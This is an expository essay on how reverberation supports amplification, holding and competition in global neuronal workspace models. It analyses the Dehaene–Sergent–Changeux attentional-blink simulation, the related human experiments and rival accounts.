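# The functions of reverberation in global neuronal workspace models

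## What reverberation is and the three jobs it can do

The attentional blink is a brief failure to notice one thing because it closely follows another. In the version Dehaene (2026) describes in a lecture, volunteers watch letters flash by and report the circled ones. They do well with the first target, T1, but often miss the second, T2, if it arrives roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after T1. They do well again at longer lags, even though T2 is no brighter. When people deny having seen T2, the first 200 milliseconds of visual processing can still be intact, according to Dehaene and Changeux's (2011) review, *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*. So the brain begins to process T2, and whatever stops that processing must last a few tenths of a second after T1 leaves the screen.

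The global neuronal workspace theory explains the blink by reverberation, which is activity that keeps going because neurons excite one another in a loop. In this account, T1 starts reverberation across much of the brain, and while it lasts T2 cannot start its own. The reverberation does three jobs. It makes the response to T1 larger than T1 alone would produce (amplification), keeps T1's representation active after the letter has gone (holding), and prevents T2's representation from entering the workspace (competition). Simulations of the theory usually use one set of connections for all three jobs, which makes them easy to mistake for one. A circuit of one or two units is enough to separate them.

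### From Baars's workspace to a network of neurons

The workspace began as an idea in psychology. In 1989, Bernard Baars proposed that the mind relies on many specialised processors that run in parallel, each working on its own kind of information, such as faces or spatial position, without needing the workspace. At any moment, a single coalition of processors gets its output into the workspace, a shared space of limited capacity. The content is then broadcast, meaning that it becomes available to all the other processors at once. Dehaene (2026) still starts from this scheme in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, the opening lecture of his course.

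Baars said little about which neurons might do it. He looked mainly to the brainstem's reticular formation and to parts of the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and mentioned connections between cortical areas only in passing, as Changeux and Dehaene (2008) point out in *The Neuronal Workspace Model*. The neuronal version centres on those cortical connections. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) divides the brain into two computational spaces. One consists of the processors, whose short and medium-range wiring keeps information local. The other is a population of neurons with long axons that exchange signals with distant cortical areas. No single area houses these workspace neurons. Most have their cell bodies in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, and the paper proposes that an area contributes to the workspace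 in proportion to its share of such cells, which is especially high in the dorsolateral prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex.

The workspace connects processors for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. Since it also reaches the circuits for speech and gesture, a person can report whatever it contains, which is why researchers rely heavily on verbal report as evidence of conscious access. Two of the 1998 postulates matter most for reverberation. The first is that the workspace is so densely interconnected that only one representation can be active in it at a time, whereas several can coexist among the processors. The second is that a representation that has entered the workspace may stay active by itself, despite changes in sensory input.

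The simulation in the same paper already gives different jobs to different connections. It modelled the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word for a different colour. Reading is the stronger habit, so the word tends to interfere. Four input units represented the words, four represented the inks, and four more units represented the naming responses. A pool of workspace units was connected to all of them. The network could name a plain colour or read a word using the processors alone, without the workspace. When it was then rewarded for naming the ink despite the word, it made a series of errors, went through about 30 trials of partly random workspace activity, and settled on a pattern that worked.

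In that final pattern, descending connections from the workspace amplified the input to the colour units and suppressed the input to the word units. The formula multiplies a unit's input by a factor between zero and two, so amplification could at most double it. Separate, strong excitatory connections among the active workspace units held the pattern between trials. After a wrong answer, a short-term rule halved the strength of the connections between units that had been active together, which destabilised the pattern and let another replace it. The rule amounts to a small removal experiment, since the pattern is no longer held once these connections are weakened.

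### Ignition and the receptors behind it

Feedforward connections, often called bottom-up, run from lower to higher areas of the cortex, for instance from the early visual areas towards the frontal lobes. Feedback connections, often called top-down, run from higher areas back to lower ones and so close a loop. Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache (2011), in *The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access*, summarise how the detailed simulations implement this loop with three kinds of receptor. Feedforward signals act on AMPA receptors, which give fast excitation. Feedback signals act mainly on NMDA receptors, whose excitation is slow and works best on neurons that are already active. In the higher areas, cells that represent different contents suppress each other through inhibitory neurons, which act on GABA receptors. Feedback also takes longer to arrive. In the version that Changeux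 and Dehaene set out, a feedforward signal reaches the next area in 3 milliseconds, while feedback takes 8 milliseconds to descend one level and 3 more for each further level.

A stimulus passes through this network in two phases. First, a wave of activity climbs the hierarchy, and its size and duration follow those of the stimulus. Then, if the higher areas respond strongly enough, their feedback boosts the lower areas that drove them, those areas drive the higher ones harder still, and the whole network jumps into a self-sustaining state. Ignition is the modellers' name for this sudden, all-or-none transition to strong activity across many areas. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, add that the network ignites into one of many possible coherent states. A subset of workspace neurons fires and inhibition silences the rest, so the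 content is determined by which neurons are active.

*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, a test of the theory with electrodes inside the skull, lists three requirements for a visual stimulus to become conscious. Neurons in the visual areas must code its features explicitly, their activity must be strong enough and last long enough, and the resulting assembly must ignite into a self-sustained reverberant state. A stimulus that is too weak or too brief to trigger self-sustaining activity is called subliminal. One that is strong enough to see but arrives while attention is elsewhere is called preconscious, like the second target missed in the attentional blink. The second stimulus is also preconscious for a while in the psychological refractory period, the delay in responding to a second task while a person is still deciding on the first. It eventually becomes conscious because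 no mask erases it in the meantime.

Not everyone accepts the preconscious category. Dehaene acknowledges that Victor Lamme and Ned Block suggest people consciously experience such a stimulus and merely cannot report it. The presence of reverberation alone will not settle the dispute, because a preconscious stimulus also sets off local loops within the visual areas. The two sides disagree about whether amplifying and holding the content inside a processor is enough for experience, or whether the content must also enter the workspace.

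The theory's proponents have also varied in how long they require the loop to sustain activity. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, predicted that a conscious state needs some degree of stable amplification for at least about 100 milliseconds. In the 2026 lecture, ignited workspace activity lasts for an arbitrary duration, and a transient burst counts as a failed ignition. A loop that meets the older requirement may well not meet the newer one. Broadcast is largely an assumption in the detailed simulations. Dehaene and colleagues supposed that further long-distance connections would carry the winning content to other cortical regions, but did not simulate them.

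Dehaene regards conscious access as a computational property that machines could in principle have, and people now ask about it most often in language models, which have no neurons and are built quite differently from brains. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists in sequence. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets the list for one token draw information from the lists for earlier tokens, with weights computed afresh each time. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. The text so far, including what the model has written, is the context. During a single pass, information travels only forward through the layers, so an ordinary language model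 has no reverberation in the neuronal sense. Earlier material stays available because attention can still draw on the context and the numbers already computed for it. Generating token by token does create a loop, but it runs through the text. A recurrent-depth model also has a loop inside the pass, because it applies the same block of layers repeatedly before producing each token.

### One unit: amplification and holding together

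The smallest circuit that reverberates is one group of neurons that excites itself. Let r be the group's firing rate, I its input from outside, w the strength of the self-excitation, and τ the time in which activity would fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value if there were neither input nor loop. Then

τ dr/dt = −r + w r + I

The term −r pulls activity down, w r feeds part of it back, and I drives it. Under a steady input, activity stops changing when r = I/(1−w), so the loop multiplies the input by a gain of 1/(1−w). Adding up the contributions from each trip round the loop gives the same result. The input contributes I on arrival, wI after one trip, w²I after two, and so on. With w = 0.8, the gain is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

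When the input stops, activity falls exponentially with a decay time of τ/(1−w), which is 100 milliseconds if τ = 20 milliseconds and w = 0.8. The loop makes the response five times larger and five times slower to fade, because both effects scale with 1/(1−w). Neuroscientists call this kind of positive feedback among similarly tuned neurons Hebbian amplification, and *Nonlinear transient amplification in recurrent neural networks with short-term plasticity* cites several studies in which it also drives persistent activity.

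A blink lasts longer than 100 milliseconds, though. For the unit to still have half of its activity 300 milliseconds after the input ends, (1−w) must be 20 × ln 2 / 300, or about 0.046, which puts w near 0.954. The gain is then nearly 22, whether or not the circuit needs that much amplification.

| Loop strength w | Gain under steady input | Decay time | Activity left after 300 ms | Response at the end of a 50 ms input, as a multiple of I |
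|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 ms | about 0% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40 ms | under 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 100 ms | 5% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 200 ms | 22% | 2.2 |
| 0.954 | 22 | 435 ms | 50% | 2.4 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,000 ms | 74% | 2.4 |

The rightmost column shows that nominal gain overstates how much a unit amplifies a brief input. A unit whose activity decays slowly also responds slowly, so a brief input ends long before the response reaches its full height. After 50 milliseconds, a unit with a nominal gain of 50 responds only slightly more than a unit with a gain of 5. At this τ, no value of w up to 1 can lift the response to a 50-millisecond flash above 2.5 times the input, which is the response of a unit that adds up its input and loses nothing. For the short stimuli of a blink experiment, pushing w towards 1 therefore makes activity last much longer but adds very little amplification.

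This arrangement is also fragile. If the loop with w = 0.954 becomes 5 per cent stronger, w passes 1 and activity grows without limit. If it becomes 5 per cent weaker, the share of activity left after 300 milliseconds drops from a half to about a quarter. Real synapses vary by more than that, so a brain that relied on this arrangement would need some way to keep finely adjusting the loop's strength.

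When τ is fixed, the gain determines the decay time, but a larger τ lengthens the decay without changing the gain. A unit with τ = 87 milliseconds and w = 0.8 takes 300 milliseconds to lose half its activity, with a gain of only 5. Slow receptors have roughly this effect, which is one reason it matters that the workspace simulations put NMDA receptors on the feedback connections. A loop with slow excitation can hold activity for longer at the same gain, but it also builds up activity more slowly.

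### A unit that stays on

Above w = 1 the straight-line equation sends activity to infinity, which no neuron can follow, because firing rates have a ceiling. Adding a ceiling and a small threshold θ, below which the unit does not respond, gives

τ dr/dt = −r + f(w r + I − θ)

where f is zero for negative values, equals its argument between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 beyond that. Take w = 1.5 and θ = 0.2, and keep τ at 20 milliseconds. With no input the unit can rest at r = 0, because the threshold blocks any response. It can also rest at r = 1, because there the loop supplies 1.5, the threshold subtracts 0.2, and the remaining 1.3 is more than enough to keep the unit at its ceiling. In between lies a tipping point at r = θ/(w−1) = 0.4. Activity that is below 0.4 when the input ends dies away, and activity above it climbs to 1 and stays there. The unit is bistable: it has two stable levels of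 activity, low and high, with a threshold between them.

A 50-millisecond input of strength 0.27 brings the unit's activity to 0.35, and the activity then fades to zero. An input of 0.29 brings it to 0.45, and it then rises to 1. An input of 0.9 also ends at 1. Because the unit settles at the same level in both successful cases, its final level shows that an input arrived but not how strong it was. Up to a point, a longer input can be weaker and still push the unit past its tipping point. An input lasting only 25 milliseconds needs a strength of about 0.43. This is the kind of joint minimum of duration and intensity that the theory sets for conscious access. Activity also rises more slowly after inputs that barely pass the tipping point. After the input of 0.29 ends, the unit takes about another 85 milliseconds to reach 0.8.

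This small unit has the main features of ignition, including the threshold, the all-or-none outcome and the late rise. It amplifies more crudely than the graded unit, because any input above the threshold produces full-size output. It does not need fine adjustment, since both stable levels survive a 5 per cent change in w in either direction. Unlike the graded unit, it can sustain activity for any length of time, but it never switches off. Dehaene and colleagues report that in the early workspace simulations, only spike-rate adaptation, a current that builds up as a neuron fires and gradually quiets it, interrupted an ignited state. In the small circuit, adaptation acts like a rising θ. Once θ passes 0.5, the high level no longer exists and the unit falls back to zero.

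In both units, the same parameter, w, controls amplification and holding. Lowering w in the graded unit makes the response both smaller and briefer. Lowering it below 1 in the bistable unit removes the high level, so the unit can no longer hold anything indefinitely. Halving w from 1.5 to 0.75, the same proportional cut that an error caused in the Stroop simulation, makes the activity fall from 1 to below 0.1 within 65 milliseconds and then keep fading towards zero.

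### Two units: competition

Neither version of the single unit can shut anything out, because there is nothing else in the circuit. Add a second unit of the graded kind, with its own input, and let each unit inhibit the other with strength c:

τ dr₁/dt = −r₁ + w r₁ − c r₂ + I₁

τ dr₂/dt = −r₂ + w r₂ − c r₁ + I₂

Firing rates cannot go below zero, so a unit that receives more inhibition than excitation falls silent. Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the rates has gain 1/(1−w+c), so inhibition shrinks the total response. Subtracting them shows that the difference between the rates has gain 1/(1−w−c), so inhibition amplifies any advantage one unit has over the other.

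If w = 0.8 and the inputs are 1.0 and 0.8, the units settle at 5 and 4 when c = 0. Each amplifies its own input without affecting the other, so two contents coexist. When c = 0.1, they settle at 4 and 2, so a 25% advantage in input produces a twofold difference in firing. Once w + c exceeds 1, here when c is above 0.2, the difference grows until the weaker unit falls silent and the stronger one settles at 5, as it would alone.

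No value of w produces this exclusion when c is zero, because competition needs inhibition, or at least some path by which one content can reduce another. Reverberation still matters because it lets weaker inhibition guarantee exclusion. Without self-excitation, c would have to exceed 1, but with w = 0.8 it only has to exceed 0.2.

The order in which inputs arrive also matters. Let c be 0.3 and suppose the first unit is already firing at 5 in response to an input of 1. It sends inhibition of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to its neighbour, so the neighbour does not respond to a new input of 1.4, though that input is 40 per cent stronger and would have won had both started together. This resembles the attentional blink, but only while T1 stays on the screen. Once T1 is removed, the first unit's activity fades with a decay time of 100 milliseconds, and after 40 milliseconds the inhibition is weak enough for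 the neighbour to respond to an input of 1. A blink lasts several times longer, so the circuit must also keep the first unit firing after its input ends.

Two bistable units with mutual inhibition do this easily. Suppose each has w = 1.5 and θ = 0.2 as before, and c = 0.4. Once the first unit has ignited, the second must overcome inhibition of 0.4 as well as its own threshold of 0.2. An input of 0.29 would have ignited it in an idle circuit but now has no effect, however long ago the first input ended. If both units reached the high level, each would receive too little input to stay there, and one would drop out. With c at 0.3 or less, both can stay on indefinitely, so the circuit has holding without exclusion. This is roughly how Dehaene and colleagues describe the processors outside the workspace, where several representations coexist.

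The pair of bistable units is a reasonable simplified model of what the theory claims about T1 and T2, except that it contains only workspace units. It therefore cannot represent the early visual response that T2 still produces when people fail to see it.

### Amplification that does not linger

The one-unit circuit suggests that a cortical area cannot boost a signal through recurrent connections without also stretching it in time. Brendan Murphy and Kenneth Miller showed in 2009 that it can, by a mechanism they named balanced amplification. It requires an excitatory and an inhibitory group, both strongly connected. In a simple form, the excitatory group (rate E) excites itself and the inhibitory group (rate H) with strength w, and the inhibitory group inhibits both with the same strength:

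τ dE/dt = −E + wE − wH + I

τ dH/dt = −H + wE − wH

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the loop terms, so the difference E − H follows the input and decays in the ordinary time τ. Adding the equations shows that the sum E + H also decays in time τ, but the difference feeds into it with strength 2w. A small imbalance between excitation and inhibition therefore drives a large joint response of both groups, without activity having to recirculate through a slow positive loop. Under steady input, E settles at (1+w)I.

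With w = 4 the gain is 5, the same as in the self-exciting unit with w = 0.8. But 100 milliseconds after the input stops, the self-exciting unit retains 37 per cent of its activity and the balanced circuit only about 3 per cent. Activity in the balanced circuit takes 29 milliseconds to fall by half, compared with 14 in a unit with no loop. Raising w increases the gain without limit but leaves the time constant at τ. At w = 4, activity in the excitatory group alone would immediately grow out of control. It is stable only because inhibition follows it so closely.

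The mechanism fits what physiologists see in sensory areas. *Active filtering*, a recent review of recurrent circuits in sensory cortex, notes that cortical responses start with the stimulus and end within a few tens of milliseconds after it stops, even though the local connections are strong enough to amplify some patterns over others. This kind of amplification could not hold T1 in the workspace. So a large response to a weak stimulus, in a brain or in a simulation, is not by itself evidence of ignition, and one also has to look at the activity that remains after the stimulus ends.

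## The 2003 model of the attentional blink

A pair of bistable units can keep T2 out of the workspace, but it has no lower areas where T2 could still produce a normal early response. Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux added those areas in a 2003 simulation of spiking neurons. Sergent's doctoral thesis, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience* (2005), presents the simulation alongside experiments that tested its main prediction on volunteers.

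### Eight columns of neurons

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux could not simulate the whole workspace neuron by neuron, so they modelled only the cells that respond to T1 or to T2. These cells belong to four areas, A to D, ordered from lowest to highest. A and B stand for fast perceptual areas such as the primary visual cortex, and C and D for higher areas in the temporal, parietal, frontal and cingulate cortex. Each area has one column of neurons for T1 and one for T2. A column contains 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons, divided equally among three layers of cortex and a matching patch of thalamus. The whole model has 960 neurons.

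Each integrate-and-fire neuron has a voltage that rises and falls with the currents it receives and otherwise leaks back towards a resting level of −67 millivolts. When the voltage passes −48 millivolts, the neuron emits a spike, drops to −80 millivolts and stays there for 4 milliseconds. Spike-rate adaptation wears off over about 200 milliseconds. A further current represents arousal, and is set high enough for neurons to oscillate and occasionally fire without any stimulus, to simulate being awake and attentive.

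The connections differ in receptor, speed and strength:

| Connection | Receptor | Decay of the current | Delay | Strength (mS/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the same target's column in the next area | AMPA | 2.4 ms | 3 ms | 0.05 |
| Down to the same target's columns in all lower areas | NMDA | 40 ms | 8 to 14 ms | 0.05 |
| Down to the other target's columns in all lower areas | NMDA | 40 ms | 8 to 14 ms | 0.025 |
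| Inhibition within a column | GABA | 7 ms | 2 ms | 0.12 |
| Inhibition between the T1 and T2 columns, in C and D only | GABA | 7 ms | 2 ms | 0.60 |

Strengths can be compared only between connections that use the same receptor. In C and D, a column inhibits its competitor five times more strongly than it inhibits itself. In A and B, the T1 and T2 columns do not inhibit each other. The modellers chose this arrangement because the blink also occurs between targets that share little early processing, such as one seen and one heard.

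In the model's formula, NMDA receptors pass more current in active neurons. About 5 per cent of their maximum conductance is available in a neuron at rest and about 15 per cent in a neuron at its firing threshold. The current only doubles, because the voltage driving it is lower at threshold.

### One trial, step by step

A simulated trial starts with a 40-millisecond input to the thalamic cells of T1's column in area A. An equal input to T2's column follows at a lag of 0 to 400 milliseconds (for example, 150).

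T1's burst of firing travels up from A to D. The higher columns send excitation back down, and about 80 milliseconds later T1's neurons are firing steadily, even though their input has ended. In C and D, T1's activity also drives the inhibitory neurons that push T2's columns well below their firing threshold.

When T2 arrives, nothing inhibits its columns in A and B, so they respond with a normal burst. The burst travels on to C, but T2's column there is too strongly inhibited to fire. Because T2's columns in C and D stay silent, they send no feedback to A and B, and T2's first wave dies away without starting reverberation.

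At a lag of 250 milliseconds, T1's activity has already decayed by the time T2 arrives, so T2 spreads through all four areas and sets off long-lasting activity like T1's. T2 also ignites when it arrives at the same moment as T1, because T1 has not yet established activity that could exclude it. This seems to conflict with the postulate that only one representation can occupy the workspace at a time, and Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux do not report what happened to T1 on those trials.

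As the lag increases, the peak firing of T2's neurons stays constant in A and B but dips temporarily in C and D. Synchrony between distant T2 neurons and power in the gamma band (here 20 to 100 Hz) also dip temporarily. The modellers used firing in C or D to measure whether the network could report T2.

The dip appears in averages over trials. On individual trials at a fixed lag, T2's firing in area D is either high or low, with little in between. The simulation contains no randomness once it is running, so the difference comes from the state of the network when the stimulus arrives. If the neurons' own oscillations are in phase with the input, the first wave is a little stronger, and the difference grows from area to area until the network ignites. When the modellers sorted trials by the outcome in area D, the successful ones also showed long-lasting extra activity in A, B and C, though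 the increase in A was small. The initial burst was unchanged in A and slightly larger in B. They attribute the early difference in B to the sorting, since trials that start slightly stronger are more likely to ignite.

The timing of the simulated blink matches the human one only loosely. The network misses T2 when it follows T1 by 100 or 150 milliseconds but has recovered by 250, about when the human blink is deepest. The modellers attribute the mismatch partly to signal delays, which they took from visual areas in monkeys and which should be longer between distant areas of the human brain. The strength of the excitatory connections and the amount of adaptation also affect how long the simulated blink lasts, so adjusting them could lengthen it without changing the mechanism.

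### What happens without the feedback

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux ran the network at a lag of 100 milliseconds, which normally produces a blink, with the feedback removed, halved in strength, or restricted to neighbouring areas. In every case T2 reached C and D and the blink disappeared. They concluded that long-distance connections are critical to the blink.

The inhibitory connections between T1 and T2 were intact in all three runs, so inhibition alone cannot keep T2 out. T1's neurons must still be firing to drive the inhibition, so excluding T2 in this network depends on holding T1. The runs do not separate holding from amplification, since the same NMDA connections do both. The modellers do not describe the opposite test, which would keep the feedback and remove the inhibition between columns. The two-unit circuit suggests that T1 and T2 would then coexist.

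The conclusion about distance is weaker than it looks, because restricting feedback to neighbouring areas also removes much of the excitation that keeps T1 active. The intact network has six feedback pathways between areas (from D to C, B and A, from C to B and A, and from B to A), and the restriction leaves only three. Halving all the feedback had the same effect on the blink. A run with only the short pathways, made stronger, would have shown whether distance itself matters, but the paper does not include one.

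### Do people see T2 all or none?

The simulation predicted that the smooth dip in people's average performance comes from averaging trials on which they saw T2 with trials on which they missed it completely. In a test of this prediction, ten French speakers watched a rapid stream of four-letter strings, each lasting 43 milliseconds with a 43-millisecond blank after it. T1 was XOOX or OXXO. T2 was a French number word, and on half the trials a blank replaced it. Participants rated T2's visibility by moving a cursor to one of 21 positions on a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility", and then reported T1's middle letters. The scale appeared 215 milliseconds after T2's onset, early enough that people were unlikely to have seen the word and forgotten it.

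Average visibility fell from 73 per cent at a lag of 86 milliseconds to 51.5 per cent at 258, and rose to 80 per cent at 688. At 258 milliseconds, 21.7 per cent of ratings were at the very bottom of the scale and 21.4 per cent at the very top. These extremes account for only 43 per cent of the ratings, so the 2003 paper's claim that participants almost never used intermediate positions is too strong. Even at the longest lag, where words were clearly visible, they received the maximum rating on only about half the trials.

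A regression in Sergent and Dehaene's fuller 2004 report is better evidence. They modelled the ratings at each shorter lag as a mixture of the ratings for words at the longest lag and the ratings for trials with no word. The mixture accounted for more than 91 per cent of the variance at each of these lags. Many blinked words therefore received the same ratings as absent words, though the fit doesn't rule out that people partly saw a minority of them.

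To check whether people had simply treated the scale as a yes-or-no question, Sergent and Dehaene showed another ten people a single word for 14 to 86 milliseconds, followed by a mask, a pattern that cuts short the processing of the word. The ratings formed one cluster that moved gradually up the scale as the word was shown for longer. A third experiment combined the two designs. When words were shown for 57 milliseconds at the short lag, 15.1 per cent of ratings were at zero and another cluster lay around 65 per cent of the way up the scale. The same people, on the same scale, gave intermediate ratings to briefly shown words and zero to words they missed altogether.

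The check creates a problem for the theory, because if conscious access always involves ignition, a masked word should also jump from unseen to seen as its duration increases. Sergent and Dehaene replied that showing a word for longer lets more detail into consciousness, from a few strokes to single letters and then the whole word, and that the average rating did seem to jump between 29 and 43 milliseconds. The thesis also reports a masking experiment by Antoine Del Cul, Dehaene and Marion Leboyer, in which a digit always lasted 16 milliseconds and only the delay before the mask varied. The ratings split into seen and unseen, as in the blink. Masking can therefore produce either pattern, probably depending partly on whether the experiment varies the amount of detail available.

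In 2022, Aytaç Karabay and colleagues also found evidence of partial knowledge in the blink itself, using continuous reports of what the target looked like. People had some knowledge of blinked targets when attending to T1 required spreading attention over more than one location, but no detectable partial knowledge when it required attending to a single location. Sergent and Dehaene showed every item in the same place, so the split they found may be specific to that kind of display.

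A possible reply is that selection has a graded stage and an all-or-none stage. Dehaene's 2026 lecture *La temporalité du traitement conscient* describes an experiment with Sébastien Marti in which people saw 12 images at nine per second and reported the one inside a green frame. A decoder could identify every image from brain recordings, including those people were not asked to report. At about 170 milliseconds, the brain's response favoured a few likely candidates to varying degrees. By about 370 milliseconds, selection had become all or none and matched what people reported, including their errors. This can reconcile graded processing with a sudden step into the workspace. It does not obviously explain why people sometimes report partial knowledge of a target, unless degraded contents can also ignite.

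### Where the brain's responses part

After a stimulus, electrodes on the scalp record a series of voltage waves. Positive waves are labelled P and negative waves N, usually with a number for their order or their latency in milliseconds. When Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux built the model, earlier work had shown that during a blink T2 still evokes the P1 and N1, which reflect visual processing, and the N400, which reflects the processing of meaning, but the P300, or P3, disappears. The modellers matched the preserved waves to the first pass through the network and the P300 to ignition.

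In 2005, Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene recorded these waves while people rated T2's visibility. P1 peaked at 96 milliseconds and N1 at 180, and neither depended on whether people saw the word. Responses to seen and unseen words diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds, and the later waves, at 300, 436 and 576 milliseconds, tracked the split in the ratings. Janson and Kranczioch (2011), in *Good vibrations, bad vibrations*, report general agreement that T2 loses its P3 only on trials where people miss it, which fits the idea of two distinct outcomes. The order of events agrees with the simulation, though the simulated ignition comes much sooner.

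However, some brain-imaging studies that Janson and Kranczioch review found less activity in early visual areas when people missed T2, which suggests an earlier loss. The model can account for this if the reduction comes from missing feedback, because area A also lacks its small late increase on missed trials. Jacoby, Visser and colleagues (2011), in *No Evidence for Early Modulation of Evoked Responses in Primary Visual Cortex*, tested the timing by showing irrelevant probes during the blink, and found no early change in the response to them. This supports the feedback explanation, although the response to a probe that people have no reason to attend to may differ from the response to a target.

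It is less certain that the blink spares the processing of meaning. In *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes*, the blink suppressed the N400 to pictures of scenes, whereas the 2003 model assumes that this component survives. If both results hold, the point at which T2's first wave stops depends on the kind of stimulus, and for scenes it comes before the brain has fully processed their meaning. *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink* presents evidence that the blink impairs perception itself, and notes that attention-based accounts can accommodate this if attention also improves perception. The workspace model could similarly attribute the perceptual loss to missing feedback, but only for losses that appear late enough for feedback to have arrived.

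A single ignition variable also cannot easily explain a finding in *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink*. The blink reduced people's sensitivity to T2 without changing their bias towards particular responses, and the loss had two parts. The N2 and P3 waves tracked failures to detect T2, while failures to discriminate it were associated with weaker synchrony between frontal and parietal electrodes at 20 to 30 Hz. In the 2003 network, T2's higher neurons either fire or stay silent, so detection and discrimination would succeed or fail together.

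### A network with no task

Human participants show an attentional blink because they are looking for T1. When Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux told the same volunteers to ignore T1, the blink was much smaller, although the stimuli were identical. The simulated network cannot follow such an instruction. Its connections are fixed to process both targets, and the first stimulus that is strong enough triggers ignition.

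Maia and Cleeremans, in *Consciousness*, compare this network with other models of attention and working memory, in which sustained prefrontal activity favours whatever is relevant to the task. The 2003 network lacks this bias, and its top-down signal is only activity left over from the previous stimulus. They add that Dehaene and colleagues acknowledged the need for such a bias and had included it in other work. The earlier Stroop simulation already had one.

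The omission is serious because a person in a blink experiment sees about ten items a second, and most of them are distractors, which seldom cause a blink. The simulation contains no distractors. If it did, and each one entered area A as strongly as T1, the first in the stream would ignite and shut out T1. The model therefore shows how a selected item can exclude another, but it does not explain how items are selected.

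Consciously perceiving T1 seems to matter more than the task of reporting it. In the same lecture, Dehaene cites an experiment by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in which T1 was so faint that people saw it only some of the time. Perception of T2 was impaired only when they had seen T1, and the impairment did not require a task on T1. *Consciousness at a Price* (Lamy, 2017) reports that conscious perception of the first event is both necessary and sufficient for the impairment, whereas spatial attention to it is neither. The workspace account predicts this, since a T1 that does not ignite the workspace cannot inhibit T2.

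*Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* offers a different explanation of the bottleneck in the 2005 experiment, using a model of task control. In this model, the prefrontal structures that set up the task first identify and store T1, and process T2 only after they have finished. T2 could then be missed because no task is ready for it, without any direct inhibition from T1's representation.

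*An Individual Differences Approach to Temporal Integration and Order Reversals* notes that some people show no blink at all, and that several researchers attribute the blink to an unhelpful attentional strategy instead of a structural limit. A workspace that holds one content at a time should limit everyone, so defenders of the model would have to suppose that T1's activity ends sooner in these people, perhaps because they give T1 less attention.

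### Three other explanations

In *The Simultaneous Type, Serial Token Model of Temporal Attention and Working Memory*, Bowman and Wyble explain the blink without inhibition between the targets in the workspace. They distinguish an item's type, meaning its features and identity, from a token, which records that the item occurred at a particular point in the sequence. The brain can activate many types in parallel, but a type must be bound to a token to enter working memory, and tokens become available one after another. When a relevant item appears, a burst of attention lasting about 100 milliseconds strengthens it. No new burst can occur until the binding is complete, because binding attaches the current token to whatever types are active, and a new item could corrupt the process. A T2 that arrives during binding gets no burst and decays before it can be bound.

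This model also makes T1 exclude T2 for a time, but it stores T1 differently. Once T1 has its token, activity in the neurons for its type can fade, because the token can later regenerate the type. Bowman and Wyble consider this an advantage because a brain that remembered an item by keeping its type active would struggle to register a repetition of that item. In the workspace model, T1's own neurons must keep firing for the blink to continue. Bowman and Wyble's model can also account for brain recordings. *Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception* uses it to generate artificial scalp signals for comparison with human ones, so a good match to the P3 would not by itself favor the workspace model.

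*A Boost and Bounce Theory of Temporal Attention* (Olivers and Meeter, 2008) gives no central role to limited capacity. It starts from findings that attention is enhanced for a while after a relevant event. According to the summary in *The Brain's Router*, a target triggers a boost, which accidentally strengthens the distractor that follows, and this interrupts the boost. On this account, the reaction to the distractor after T1 shuts T2 out, and T1 itself need not take up any limited capacity.

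The model most similar to the 2003 model has no hierarchy of areas. Silverstein and Lansner (2011), in *Is attentional blink a byproduct of neocortical attractors?*, simulated a small patch of cortex with 6,912 neurons. It stored 16 patterns as attractors, which are patterns of activity that the network settles into and sustains for a while. They stimulated 14 patterns in turn, 100 milliseconds apart, and counted a target as recognised if its pattern spread across the patch and lasted more than 100 milliseconds after the input. Once T1's pattern was active, inhibition blocked other patterns until adaptation and weakening synapses ended T1's activity.

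Their simulation contains distractors and a simple task bias. Throughout each trial, a small current raised the voltage of the neurons for both targets by 0.75 millivolts and lowered that of the distractors' neurons by the same amount. This partly answers Maia and Cleeremans's criticism, although the bias is put in by hand. The simulated patch showed an attentional blink, which shrank when the targets were more salient.

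Silverstein and Lansner also made the inhibition stronger and longer-lasting to imitate benzodiazepines, drugs that enhance the effect of GABA. The blink lengthened, as it does in people who take these drugs. The two-unit circuit could explain why. Raising the inhibition c from 0.3 to 0.6 would extend the time during which T1's fading activity excludes an equal input from about 40 milliseconds to about 110. The result supports competition through inhibition, which is also part of the 2003 model. It counts against the claim that a blink requires long-distance feedback, because connections within a patch about two millimetres across were enough to produce one. Silverstein and Lansner suggest that the interference happens in the parietal or prefrontal cortex, so the two models disagree more about whether local or long-distance loops hold T1 than about where those loops are.

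### Several targets in a row

T2 often escapes the blink if it is the next item after T1, about 100 milliseconds later, an effect called lag-1 sparing. The human ratings show it in part, since visibility was 73 per cent at 86 milliseconds and 51.5 per cent at 258. In the 2003 network, however, the blink occurs at 100 milliseconds and is over by 250. Slower connections might delay the blink, but the network would still need some way to admit two targets that arrive close together.

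Longer runs of targets are harder for the model to explain. Vincent Di Lollo and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who saw three targets of the same category in immediate succession identified the third about as well as the first. When the middle item came from a different category, they did worse on the third. The third target arrived about 200 milliseconds after the first, well within the usual blink period. If T1's ignition alone caused the blink, it should have excluded the third target in both cases.

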